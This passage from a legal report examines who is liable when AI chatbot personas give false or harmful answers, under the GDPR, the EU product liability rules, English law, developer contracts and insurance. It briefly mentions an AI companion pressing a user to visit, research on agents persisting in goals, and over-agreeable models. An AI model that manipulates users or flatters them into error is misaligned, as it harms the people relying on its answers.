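When he complained to OpenAI, he got a template reply, even though the company by then knew of a specific and terrible error about him. That reply is better evidence against OpenAI than its warning to users that its output may be inaccurate. noyb argues that by giving this warning the company has in effect admitted it can't comply with the GDPR, but the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection, and a company can warn of errors while working hard to prevent them.

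OpenAI could have deleted the old conversation, which is a stored text, but it was still there when noyb filed the complaint. The model is much harder to correct. It composed the story word by word from patterns in its training data, not from a record on Holmen that someone could amend. It may therefore contain no single false fact to replace, and model editing is unreliable even when there is one. OpenAI could also block every answer containing his name, but that would block true answers along with the story, including those about anyone who shares the name.

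OpenAI did improve its system generally by releasing a model that can search the web. noyb concedes that this may make the error less likely to recur, and OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned an earlier version. Google made a similar argument in Munich and lost. Web search also helps least with people like Holmen, about whom little is published online.

The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggests a fine, which under the GDPR can reach 4% of global turnover. Compliance with an order simply to make the model accurate would be hard to check. The authority would do better to specify a test, such as several hundred differently worded questions about Holmen, repeated whenever OpenAI releases a new model.

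One heading in the complaint also includes a request that OpenAI notify "all the recipients of the output", although the paragraph beneath it doesn't mention them. Article 19 of the GDPR supports this request, because it requires a controller that corrects or erases information to tell everyone to whom it disclosed it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. None of the American statutes on chatbots contains such a duty. Notification would achieve little in Holmen's case, since Holmen is the only known recipient, but it could matter a great deal if a persona had told 200 account holders that their neighbour was a thief.

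The complaint also depends on a dispute over which country's regulator should handle it. A company normally deals with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base, and OpenAI has an office in Dublin. noyb argues that this office, which opened in September 2023, mostly handles sales and has no real say over the model. As evidence, it cites LinkedIn, where it found 22 employees. No decision had surfaced by early December 2026, more than 20 months after the complaint.

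Holmen has not asked for money, and the authority couldn't award him any. But Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation in court for harm from a breach, including distress. They would claim against the controller, which for ChatGPT is OpenAI, the company that trained, released and runs the model. A shop that rents a model would normally be the controller for what its persona says about customers, because it decides what the persona is for. If two companies decide this together, the person harmed can pursue either one.

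### When software counts as a product

New product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026, replacing those from 1985. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive explicitly covers software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. Under these rules, Liang could not have lost in Europe merely because the app he used was a service.

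Under the same passage, information, such as media files and e-books, is not a product. This exclusion will cause the most trouble for claims about personas. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

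A company could say that its persona's dangerous advice is information too. The injured person would answer that the fault lies in the software that composed the advice. The directive gives that answer some support, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The injured person has the better argument where the persona invented the advice or fitted it to one user's situation. If the persona accurately repeated a mistake from somebody's manual, the newspaper case is a much closer match.

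Several companies can be liable for the same persona. Whoever developed it or had it developed can be liable as its manufacturer, and so can any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on it. A bank could thus be the manufacturer of an assistant without having written any code. The developer of the underlying model can be liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model made the persona defective. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the persona's design or from instructions its customer gave it.

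If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Distributors and some online platforms are liable only if nobody can identify such a company in the EU. Even then, they can avoid liability by naming one, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked. Where several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can settle afterwards who pays what. Terms of service can't reduce the amount the injured person can claim.

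Warnings offer less protection here than they did in Hangzhou, because under the directive they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after launch from software under its control, including updates. It has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. That should be hard to establish for hallucinations, which every developer knows about, but easier for a new kind of failure.

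### How an injured person proves a defect

Moffatt had no way to learn how Air Canada tested its chatbot. Under the directive, claimants who present enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. For a persona, this could include conversation logs, system prompts and test results. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present complicated material in an understandable form.

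If a company fails to disclose what it must, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

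If a case is so complex that proving the defect or its effect remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or effect is likely. Under the directive, which mentions AI in this context, claimants don't have to explain how the system works. The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and good test records should help it do so.

### Which losses count

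The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property of any value, unless the owner used the property only for work, and the loss of data that the owner never used for work. Compensation includes resulting financial losses, such as wages lost during a hospital stay.

This directive doesn't cover financial loss on its own, so it would not have compensated Moffatt, who lost money but suffered no injury. It doesn't cover damage to reputation either, and only natural persons can claim, which would exclude both Campact and the Minnesota solar company that is suing Google. Someone defamed by a persona could claim if they became clinically depressed as a result, but Holmen's complaint describes him only as deeply troubled. The directive does cover the kind of losses at issue in Garcia's case, though a European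 court would still have to decide whether the app was defective and caused her son's death.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the old rules. But a substantial modification, including one made through an update or an AI system's continued learning, legally creates a new product. A persona launched in 2024 could therefore come under the new directive in 2027 after its owner replaced the model, even if its name and face stayed the same.

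### Which countries are ready

The directive requires governments to write it into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. The Netherlands and Slovakia had bills before parliament at that time. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and the new rules will apply there on time, according to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

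Other countries will be late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a committee of the Swedish parliament has backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. People injured in these countries may have to rely for a time on laws written with physical goods in mind.

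The national laws will also differ somewhat. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries keeping the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. A company might therefore lose a case in Helsinki that it would win in Berlin.

### The directive that Brussels dropped

The new product rules do not cover lost money or damaged reputations, so people with those losses usually depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. The proposal, since withdrawn, would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

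The proposal would have helped people harmed by personas less than its name suggests. It would not have made companies liable without fault. Its rules on evidence covered only high-risk AI, which excludes most AI shop assistants and companions. For other systems, a court could have presumed that a company's fault led to the AI's output only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. That presumption might still have helped someone who could show that a company had ignored a warning but could not prove that this led to a particular false sentence.

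The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025). The withdrawal became official that October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument has some force because each country would have written its own version, but dropping the directive leaves 27 separate sets of fault rules in place. Her argument therefore supports a single EU regulation better than it supports withdrawal.

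The European Parliament's committee on consumer protection also opposed the proposal, calling it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Poland, which was chairing the governments' negotiations, still wanted to continue. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation. It suggests that American opposition may have played a part, though the timing alone is weak evidence.

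The argument returned to Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone accepts that the manufacturer must pay. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her reply doesn't address the complaint, because the AI Act doesn't provide for damages. But the charger is a poor example too, because the new product rules already cover AI that injures people. A stronger argument for a new law is that people like Moffatt, who lost money, have to prove carelessness.

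### One false answer under all three laws

Imagine that a German chain of bicycle shops launches an assistant called Mila in January 2027, using an American company's model. A customer named Eva asks about her cargo bike. Mila tells her that Jonas Weber, the mechanic who serviced it, left the tyres dangerously soft and that she should pump them up to 8 bar. Weber had set them correctly, and the tyres can take only 4 bar. Eva follows the advice, and one bursts as she rides home. She breaks her wrist and loses €600 in wages. The crash also ruins a €900 laptop that she uses for work and at home. She tells her neighbours that Weber is incompetent.

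Under the AI Act, the chain is probably Mila's provider because it had the assistant built and put its own brand on it. The chat opened with a clear notice that Mila is an AI, so the chain met its duty towards Eva. A private answer about tyres doesn't need a public-interest label. If the notice had been missing, the authorities could have fined the chain, but Eva would still have needed another way to recover her money.

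Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Weber can require the chain to correct Mila's claim about his work, because it is inaccurate information about a living person. The chain would then normally have to tell Eva that Weber had done nothing wrong. He can also seek compensation in court if he proves that a breach of the GDPR harmed him. But he can't use the GDPR to make Mila give the right tyre pressure, because that figure isn't information about him.

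Eva's best claim is under the new product liability rules. The chain put its name on Mila, so Eva can sue the chain as the manufacturer for her injury, her lost wages and the laptop. She could also claim for private files lost with the laptop, but not for files she had used for work. If the model itself was defective, she could sue its developer too. The chain would argue that "8 bar" is information and not a product, and Eva would reply that defective software had composed unsafe advice for her bike. If the chain refused to obey an order to disclose Mila's logs, the court would presume a defect. The court might still reduce Eva's compensation, because most tyres have the maximum pressure printed on the side and she could have looked.

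The product rules don't compensate Weber for his lost reputation. They also wouldn't compensate Eva if she had noticed the mistake in time and only spent €40 on a stronger pump. Both would have to turn to ordinary German law.

Suppose Mila had also told 50 other customers to use 8 bar, without mentioning any mechanic. Nobody could demand a correction under the GDPR, and customers whose tyres hadn't burst would have no product claim. None of the three laws would expressly require the chain to write to these customers, but the chain would be foolish not to, because any of them could still be injured and sue.

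## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and operator

Eva, the cyclist with the burst tyre, could claim her full loss from the bicycle retailer, which could then seek part of the money from the model's developer. These are separate disputes and need different rules. For her claim, Eva needs one solvent company that she can identify and sue. The companies behind the persona can then take months to agree on a fair way to share the cost without delaying her compensation.

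A deployer may be right to blame its supplier, but the customer should still be paid, and the supplier can then reimburse the deployer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) distinguishes three approaches to AI harm: assigning blame to deter it, leaving it to market incentives, and getting relief to victims quickly. Speed matters most in the customer's claim, while deterrence matters more when the companies later divide the cost, because only they can change the persona.

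### Who ought to pay

Courts have often started by asking who had control. The judges in Hamm stressed that Aesthetify could influence its chatbot, and the judges in Munich stressed that only Google could influence its overviews. It seems unfair to blame anyone for something they couldn't change. But control over a persona is usually divided among several companies. Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain* summarises research on how companies that build services now delegate much of the underlying technology to others, each of which controls only its own part. A shop may control the refund policy, a vendor the prompt and a developer the model. Judging companies by their actual control can also reward neglect, since a company that never asks to see its persona's logs has less control. Courts should therefore count the control a company could reasonably have had.

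Another principle is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. The American legal scholar Gregory Keating defends this as a matter of fairness. The principle explains well why a shop that saves money by replacing staff with a persona shouldn't leave its customers with the losses, but it is much less useful for dividing those losses among the companies involved. If a shop pays a vendor £1,500 a month and the vendor passes £150 of that to the developer, the developer's share of any loss would be small even when its model was the sole cause.

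In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent the next one. Applied carelessly, this principle would put the cost on the customer, because Moffatt could have found Air Canada's actual policy with one click. The comparison should include the time all customers would spend checking. If 50,000 customers a month each spend two minutes checking what a persona told them about returns, they spend about 1,670 hours together, while one employee could test the same answers in a day. A harder problem is that judges often can't tell afterwards whose precaution would have been cheapest, especially when the companies keep the relevant records to themselves.

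*AI and Liability* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) argues for the simplest principle, that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and the law should treat them that way. A company is bound when its human agent signs a contract in its name, and it is liable when its human writers get a summary wrong. If using AI changed either result, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

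This rule is very good for the customer, who can see whose name is on the persona, but it holds only the deployer responsible. Pinsent Masons reported that the UK government, replying to a House of Lords committee, warned that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks they can't fully understand or mitigate, because those risks arise while somebody else is training the model. If the deployer always bears the final cost, the developer has too little reason to fix faults that only it can fix.

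The deployer should pay the customer, whoever was at fault. The companies should then divide the cost mainly according to which of them could have prevented the error most cheaply, given the control each had or should have had. If they are equal on that test, the one that benefited more should pay more. If everyone was careful and the persona still misled people, the deployer should bear the loss as a cost of doing business through a persona.

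### Judging software that intends nothing

Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended, and a company might escape them by having software speak for it. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts either presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or judge the people behind it by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what they intended. In general, replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care. For example, a firm whose AI manages clients' money as a trustee would owe them the same high standard as a human trustee.

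Ayres and Balkin argue that each company's duty to a person the model defames depends on its role in the supply chain. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't call people to check a story. They say its designers should choose training material carefully, filter and test its output, and keep updating the model, even if they also provide a warning.

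The proposal is harder to accept when the plaintiff is a public figure, who in America must prove actual malice, as Starbuck must against Google. Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people behind the AI had acted reasonably. They argue that the stricter rule exists so that people aren't afraid to speak, and that software has no such fear. But the company running the software does, and if every mistake about a senator could lead to a negligence suit, a cautious developer might stop its model from discussing senators' records. Readers would then lose accurate answers as well as false ones. This objection matters less for a shop's persona that misstates a refund rule, since carelessness is already the usual test there.

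Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to keep intention in some cases. Drawing on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, they propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Treating conduct this way wouldn't make the AI a legal person. It might help with a companion that keeps pressing a user to visit, but it adds nothing to a dispute over a return period.

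### When nobody seems to be to blame, or the wrong person does

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame someone for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, so at some point neither its maker nor its user can predict or control it. The machine can't bear the blame itself, which leaves nobody responsible for what it does.

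Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that negligence and product liability are poorly suited to cases where nobody is visibly acting and the machine's actions are almost inherently unforeseeable. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars who doubt that developers and deployers can be liable start by assuming that AI is uniquely disruptive.

For most false statements by personas, the gap is much smaller than Matthias's argument suggests. An airline can't predict which suitcase it will lose next week, but it knows it will lose some, so it pays for them and keeps a tracing desk. Likewise, a company can't predict which of its persona's sentences will misstate a price, but it can expect such errors and test for them. A gap can remain when a new kind of failure appears, or when several careful companies together produce a bad result. Even then, the law can decide who pays without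 deciding that anyone deserves blame. In *Machines Without Principals*, David Vladeck treats today's machines as instruments of people and companies that answer for them, and expects trouble only from fully autonomous ones. A persona that explains a shop's refund policy is plainly such an instrument.

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where much of the blame fell on operators and pilots who were struggling with confusing automated systems.

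Personas produce less dramatic examples of crumple zones. A newspaper asks reporters to check an AI's rewriting of their stories, then blames them for an error they missed. A support worker has to tell an angry courier that a chatbot's promise of a refund doesn't count. Customers can be crumple zones too, as when mock jurors shifted blame from an AI to the victim.

An organisation can address both problems by deciding in advance who does what. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) starts from the idea that developers and deployers have distinct responsibilities over a system's life. If a named manager has agreed to check the persona's refund answers every week and the checks stop, the organisation knows who failed without having to predict the model's behaviour. But naming someone without giving them the means to act can create another crumple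 zone. A junior employee who must "monitor the assistant" but can't read its logs or turn it off will be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent.

### How English law would treat the chain

Few AI cases have reached the English courts. The best guide so far is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that covers unintended harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, released it on 7 July 2026. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects them to find it persuasive.

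The taskforce comes close to Schneier's position on false statements by chatbots. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to a chatbot's users. If a business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, a court is likely to attribute the words to the business. The court may be less likely to do so if the business clearly says that an AI wrote the answers and nobody reviews them. A shop will find it hard to rely on such a disclaimer if it has put the persona at its help desk and wants customers to act on the persona's answers.

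The legal route differs from Schneier's, however. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself, which is called vicarious liability. Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because it isn't a legal person that can commit a wrong. But some organisations owe duties they can't hand over, so a hospital trust might have to compensate a patient for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step. It could then seek a share of the compensation from the supplier under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

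Further up the chain, liability depends heavily on how specific the product is. The developer of a narrow tool can foresee the effects of the tool's mistakes, so it probably owes a duty of care. The developer of a general-purpose model usually can't foresee a particular use, and is unlikely to be liable for uses that are unforeseeable or that others haven't tested properly. A&O Shearman describes companies between the developer and the deployer as a "squeezed middle". For example, a vendor that builds shop assistants on a rented model may have to compensate the shop that uses them but be unable to recover the money from the model's developer.

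Two of the taskforce's conclusions could discourage good behaviour. The first is that a vendor that sends out updates to reduce a danger may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman thinks the risk of not updating probably outweighs this one, because failing to update could itself be careless and would leave more people to be harmed. The second is that, in defamation, a company that reviews AI text by hand before publication is more likely to count as its publisher. But so is a company that deliberately uses AI to publish to the public in the course of business. Some common defences also aren't available for text that no human reviewed, so a broadcaster gains little by skipping review.

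Opaque software gives companies only a limited excuse. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" mean that a company needn't have foreseen the exact sentence. If a defendant failed to keep records, a court can also read the claimant's evidence more generously. If several companies' carelessness combined to cause one loss, each may be liable if it contributed materially to that loss. This could apply to a false answer produced by a vague policy, a loose prompt and an over-agreeable model.

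The taskforce still accepts that "liability gaps" may appear where nobody can prove what caused an autonomous decision, the Law Gazette reports. Britain's product liability law is much narrower than the EU's new rules and probably doesn't cover software sold on its own, though the Law Commission is reviewing it. If no contract applies and nobody was at fault, the person harmed generally bears the loss. The taskforce's statement leaves out data protection, public authorities' use of AI and the formation of contracts by AI, so it wouldn't settle a case like New York City's or a dispute over a promise like the one Liang received.

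### What the developers' contracts say

The taskforce expects companies to divide losses among themselves mainly by contract. Many of those contracts already exist, because anyone who builds a persona on a rented model has to accept the developer's terms. The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
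|---|---|---|
| Does the developer promise accurate answers? | No | No |
| Who must check them? | The customer, which must also warn users to verify factual claims | The customer, which is "solely responsible" for their use |
| Which outsiders' claims against the customer will the developer cover? | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Which outsiders' claims against the developer must the customer cover? | Those about its inputs and data, or about certain prohibited uses | Those about its applications or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |
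| What is the limit on most other liability? | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the 12 months before the event |

Both contracts also exclude most indirect losses, such as lost profits. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a page that tracks changes to such documents, shows that the terms dated 1 January 2026 keep OpenAI's cap and this exclusion.

The "customer" here is the company that buys access to the model, which may be a vendor the public has never heard of. If a shopper sued OpenAI over that vendor's persona, the vendor would have to cover OpenAI's costs, and the cap wouldn't apply. If OpenAI's model failed, the cap would normally limit what the vendor could recover. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower because it doesn't make customers cover every claim about their applications.

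Developers have a fair case for some limits on their liability. A company that earns pennies from a conversation can't tell whether its model is being used to explain a returns policy or the dose of a medicine, and unlimited liability would raise the price for everyone. The case is much weaker for faults that only the developer can see. A developer that knows its latest update made the model worse at following documents should have to tell its customers, and pay if it doesn't.

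OpenAI shifts more responsibility to the people who build with and use its consumer products. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), people who build customised versions of ChatGPT are solely responsible, as between themselves and OpenAI, for output based on their instructions. If the teenager who wrote Dr Frost had used ChatGPT to do so, OpenAI could argue that she was responsible for the invented licence number. The same terms make users responsible for supervising AI agents and for what those agents do on their behalf. That is reasonable when a user has set a reckless spending limit, but a user who asked for a train ticket and had a false statement sent in their name would be held responsible simply for being the person closest to the agent.

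These terms don't bind a shopper who never accepted them, but they determine which company bears the loss, and it is often the one that dealt with the public. Pinsent Masons warns that vendors may pass a developer's disclaimers down to their own customers. Mondaq's *AI vendor liability squeeze* warns that a deployer may be left fully responsible for failures it couldn't control or predict.

### What insurance adds

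Ordinary business liability policies mainly cover injury and damaged property, and some also cover defamation. They usually don't cover claims from customers who only lost money, such as those given a wrong refund rule. For that, a shop generally needs professional indemnity cover or something similar.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and insurers can add them to general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a far broader exclusion for policies covering professional mistakes and company directors. Other insurers see a market in covering AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers claims over failing AI tools, including chatbots. It pays if the tool performs worse than the insurer expected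 at the start. A claim might qualify if a bot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but might not if the bot had been giving wrong answers 5% of the time all along.

A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers false statements by its persona, including those that cause purely financial losses. It should also ask what it may say after an error, because liability policies commonly forbid a business to admit liability without the insurer's consent. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales doesn't by itself amount to an admission of negligence. But a statement like Fernhill's, which says "That was our fault" and explains why, goes further than an apology, so the shop should clear the wording with the insurer in advance.

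### Dividing a £40,000 loss

Suppose a British retailer sells made-to-measure blinds, which customers can't return. Its AI persona, which a vendor runs on a developer's model, tells people the blinds are returnable. Relying on this, 160 customers buy blinds that don't suit them and lose £250 each, £40,000 in total.

The retailer should pay all 160 customers. They bought from the retailer, and under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 it would have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe what its persona told them, which it could hardly do if it knew its own rule. How much it can recover from the others depends on what went wrong. The percentages below are judgements, and a sensible arbitrator could move any of them by ten points or more.

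If the cause was an outdated document, a fair division would be 90% of the loss to the retailer and 10% to the vendor. The retailer's staff changed the rule but left the old page in the persona's files. The vendor's software had flagged two conflicting pages, but nobody at the vendor passed on the warning. The developer owes nothing, because its model accurately repeated what it received.

The division of responsibility reverses when the prompt is faulty. The vendor wrote in the prompt that every order could be returned within 30 days and forgot the exception for made-to-measure goods. The retailer had a chance to read the prompt but approved it without doing so. The vendor should bear 80% of the responsibility and the retailer 20%.

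The hardest case is a model that failed to follow a correct document. Say the developer announced an update but left out that its own tests had shown the new version was worse at following documents. The vendor had promised to retest after every update and didn't. The retailer had turned down an automatic check on refund answers that would have cost £50 a month. The vendor might bear 50%, the developer 30% and the retailer 20%. The vendor's share is the largest because retesting was the cheapest remedy. If the model went wrong in one conversation out of 50, 149 test questions would have had a 95% chance of catching the fault.

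Under the contracts, the vendor is liable to the retailer for its own mistakes and those of its suppliers, but only up to 12 months' fees, or £18,000. The developer has promised the vendor nothing about accuracy.

| Cause | Retailer: fair share | Retailer: after contracts | Vendor: fair share | Vendor: after contracts | Developer: fair share | Developer: after contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
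| Outdated document | £36,000 | £36,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Faulty prompt | £8,000 | £22,000 | £32,000 | £18,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Model ignored the document | £8,000 | £22,000 | £20,000 | £18,000 | £12,000 | £0 |

The last two rows have the same outcome despite different causes. The vendor pays no more than £18,000, however careless it was. The developer avoids liability because of its disclaimer rather than its cap. The retailer has no contract with the developer, and the vendor can't easily claim for breach of a promise the developer never made. The Contribution Act probably won't help the retailer either, because it covers only those who are themselves liable to the customers, and a general-purpose developer probably isn't.

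A cap based on fees is worst for small shops. If the retailer had paid the vendor only £300 a month, the cap would be £3,600, and the retailer would bear £36,400 of the loss from a faulty prompt. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but challenging the cap in court could cost more than the loss. A retailer would do better to negotiate a cap based on how much harm the persona could do before anyone noticed.

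The retailer can estimate how much regular testing would save. If 1,000 people a week ask about returning made-to-measure goods and the model misleads one in 50, 20 people get the wrong answer. If a quarter of them buy because of it, at a loss of £250 each, the total is £1,250 a week, or £40,000 over 32 weeks. A monthly test that caught the fault after four weeks would have limited the loss to £5,000, saving £35,000, which is more than the retailer could gain from any clause in the contract.

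### A page to fill in before launch

The retailer, as deployer, should fill in a page like this with the vendor before the persona starts answering customers. The page should list a name, a deputy and a telephone number beside each job title.

| Duty | Who does it | What they must have the power to do | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Retailer's head of customer service | Refuse a launch, or any change to the prompt, documents or model | Test results from the vendor, and notice of model changes and known faults from the developer |
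| Monitor | Vendor's service manager, with a retailer employee reading a sample of answers each week | Switch the persona off at any hour | Full logs, which both companies can read |
| Correct | Retailer's policy manager for documents, vendor's lead engineer for the prompt and checks | Make an urgent change the same day, then retest | A developer contact for faults in the model, and an earlier version to return to |
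| Notify | Retailer's customer records manager | Write to affected customers within three working days, before anyone has settled who was at fault | A list of affected conversations from the vendor |
| Sign the apology | Head of customer service, or the chief executive after a serious injury | Admit the error and offer refunds up to an agreed sum | A confirmed cause, and wording the insurer has already seen |

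The developer has no row because most developers won't accept one from a small customer. If the developer refuses to give notice of changes, the vendor has to assume the model may have changed and test it on a fixed schedule. A shop with three employees may have to put one name in several rows, but someone besides the person who wrote the prompt should also read the answers.

The contract with the vendor should match the page, or the vendor may later say that it wasn't paid to keep logs. The two companies can then run a drill in which someone puts a false return rule into a test copy of the persona without telling the people who monitor it. That person times how long the monitors take to notice the false rule, switch the persona off and list the customers who would need a letter.
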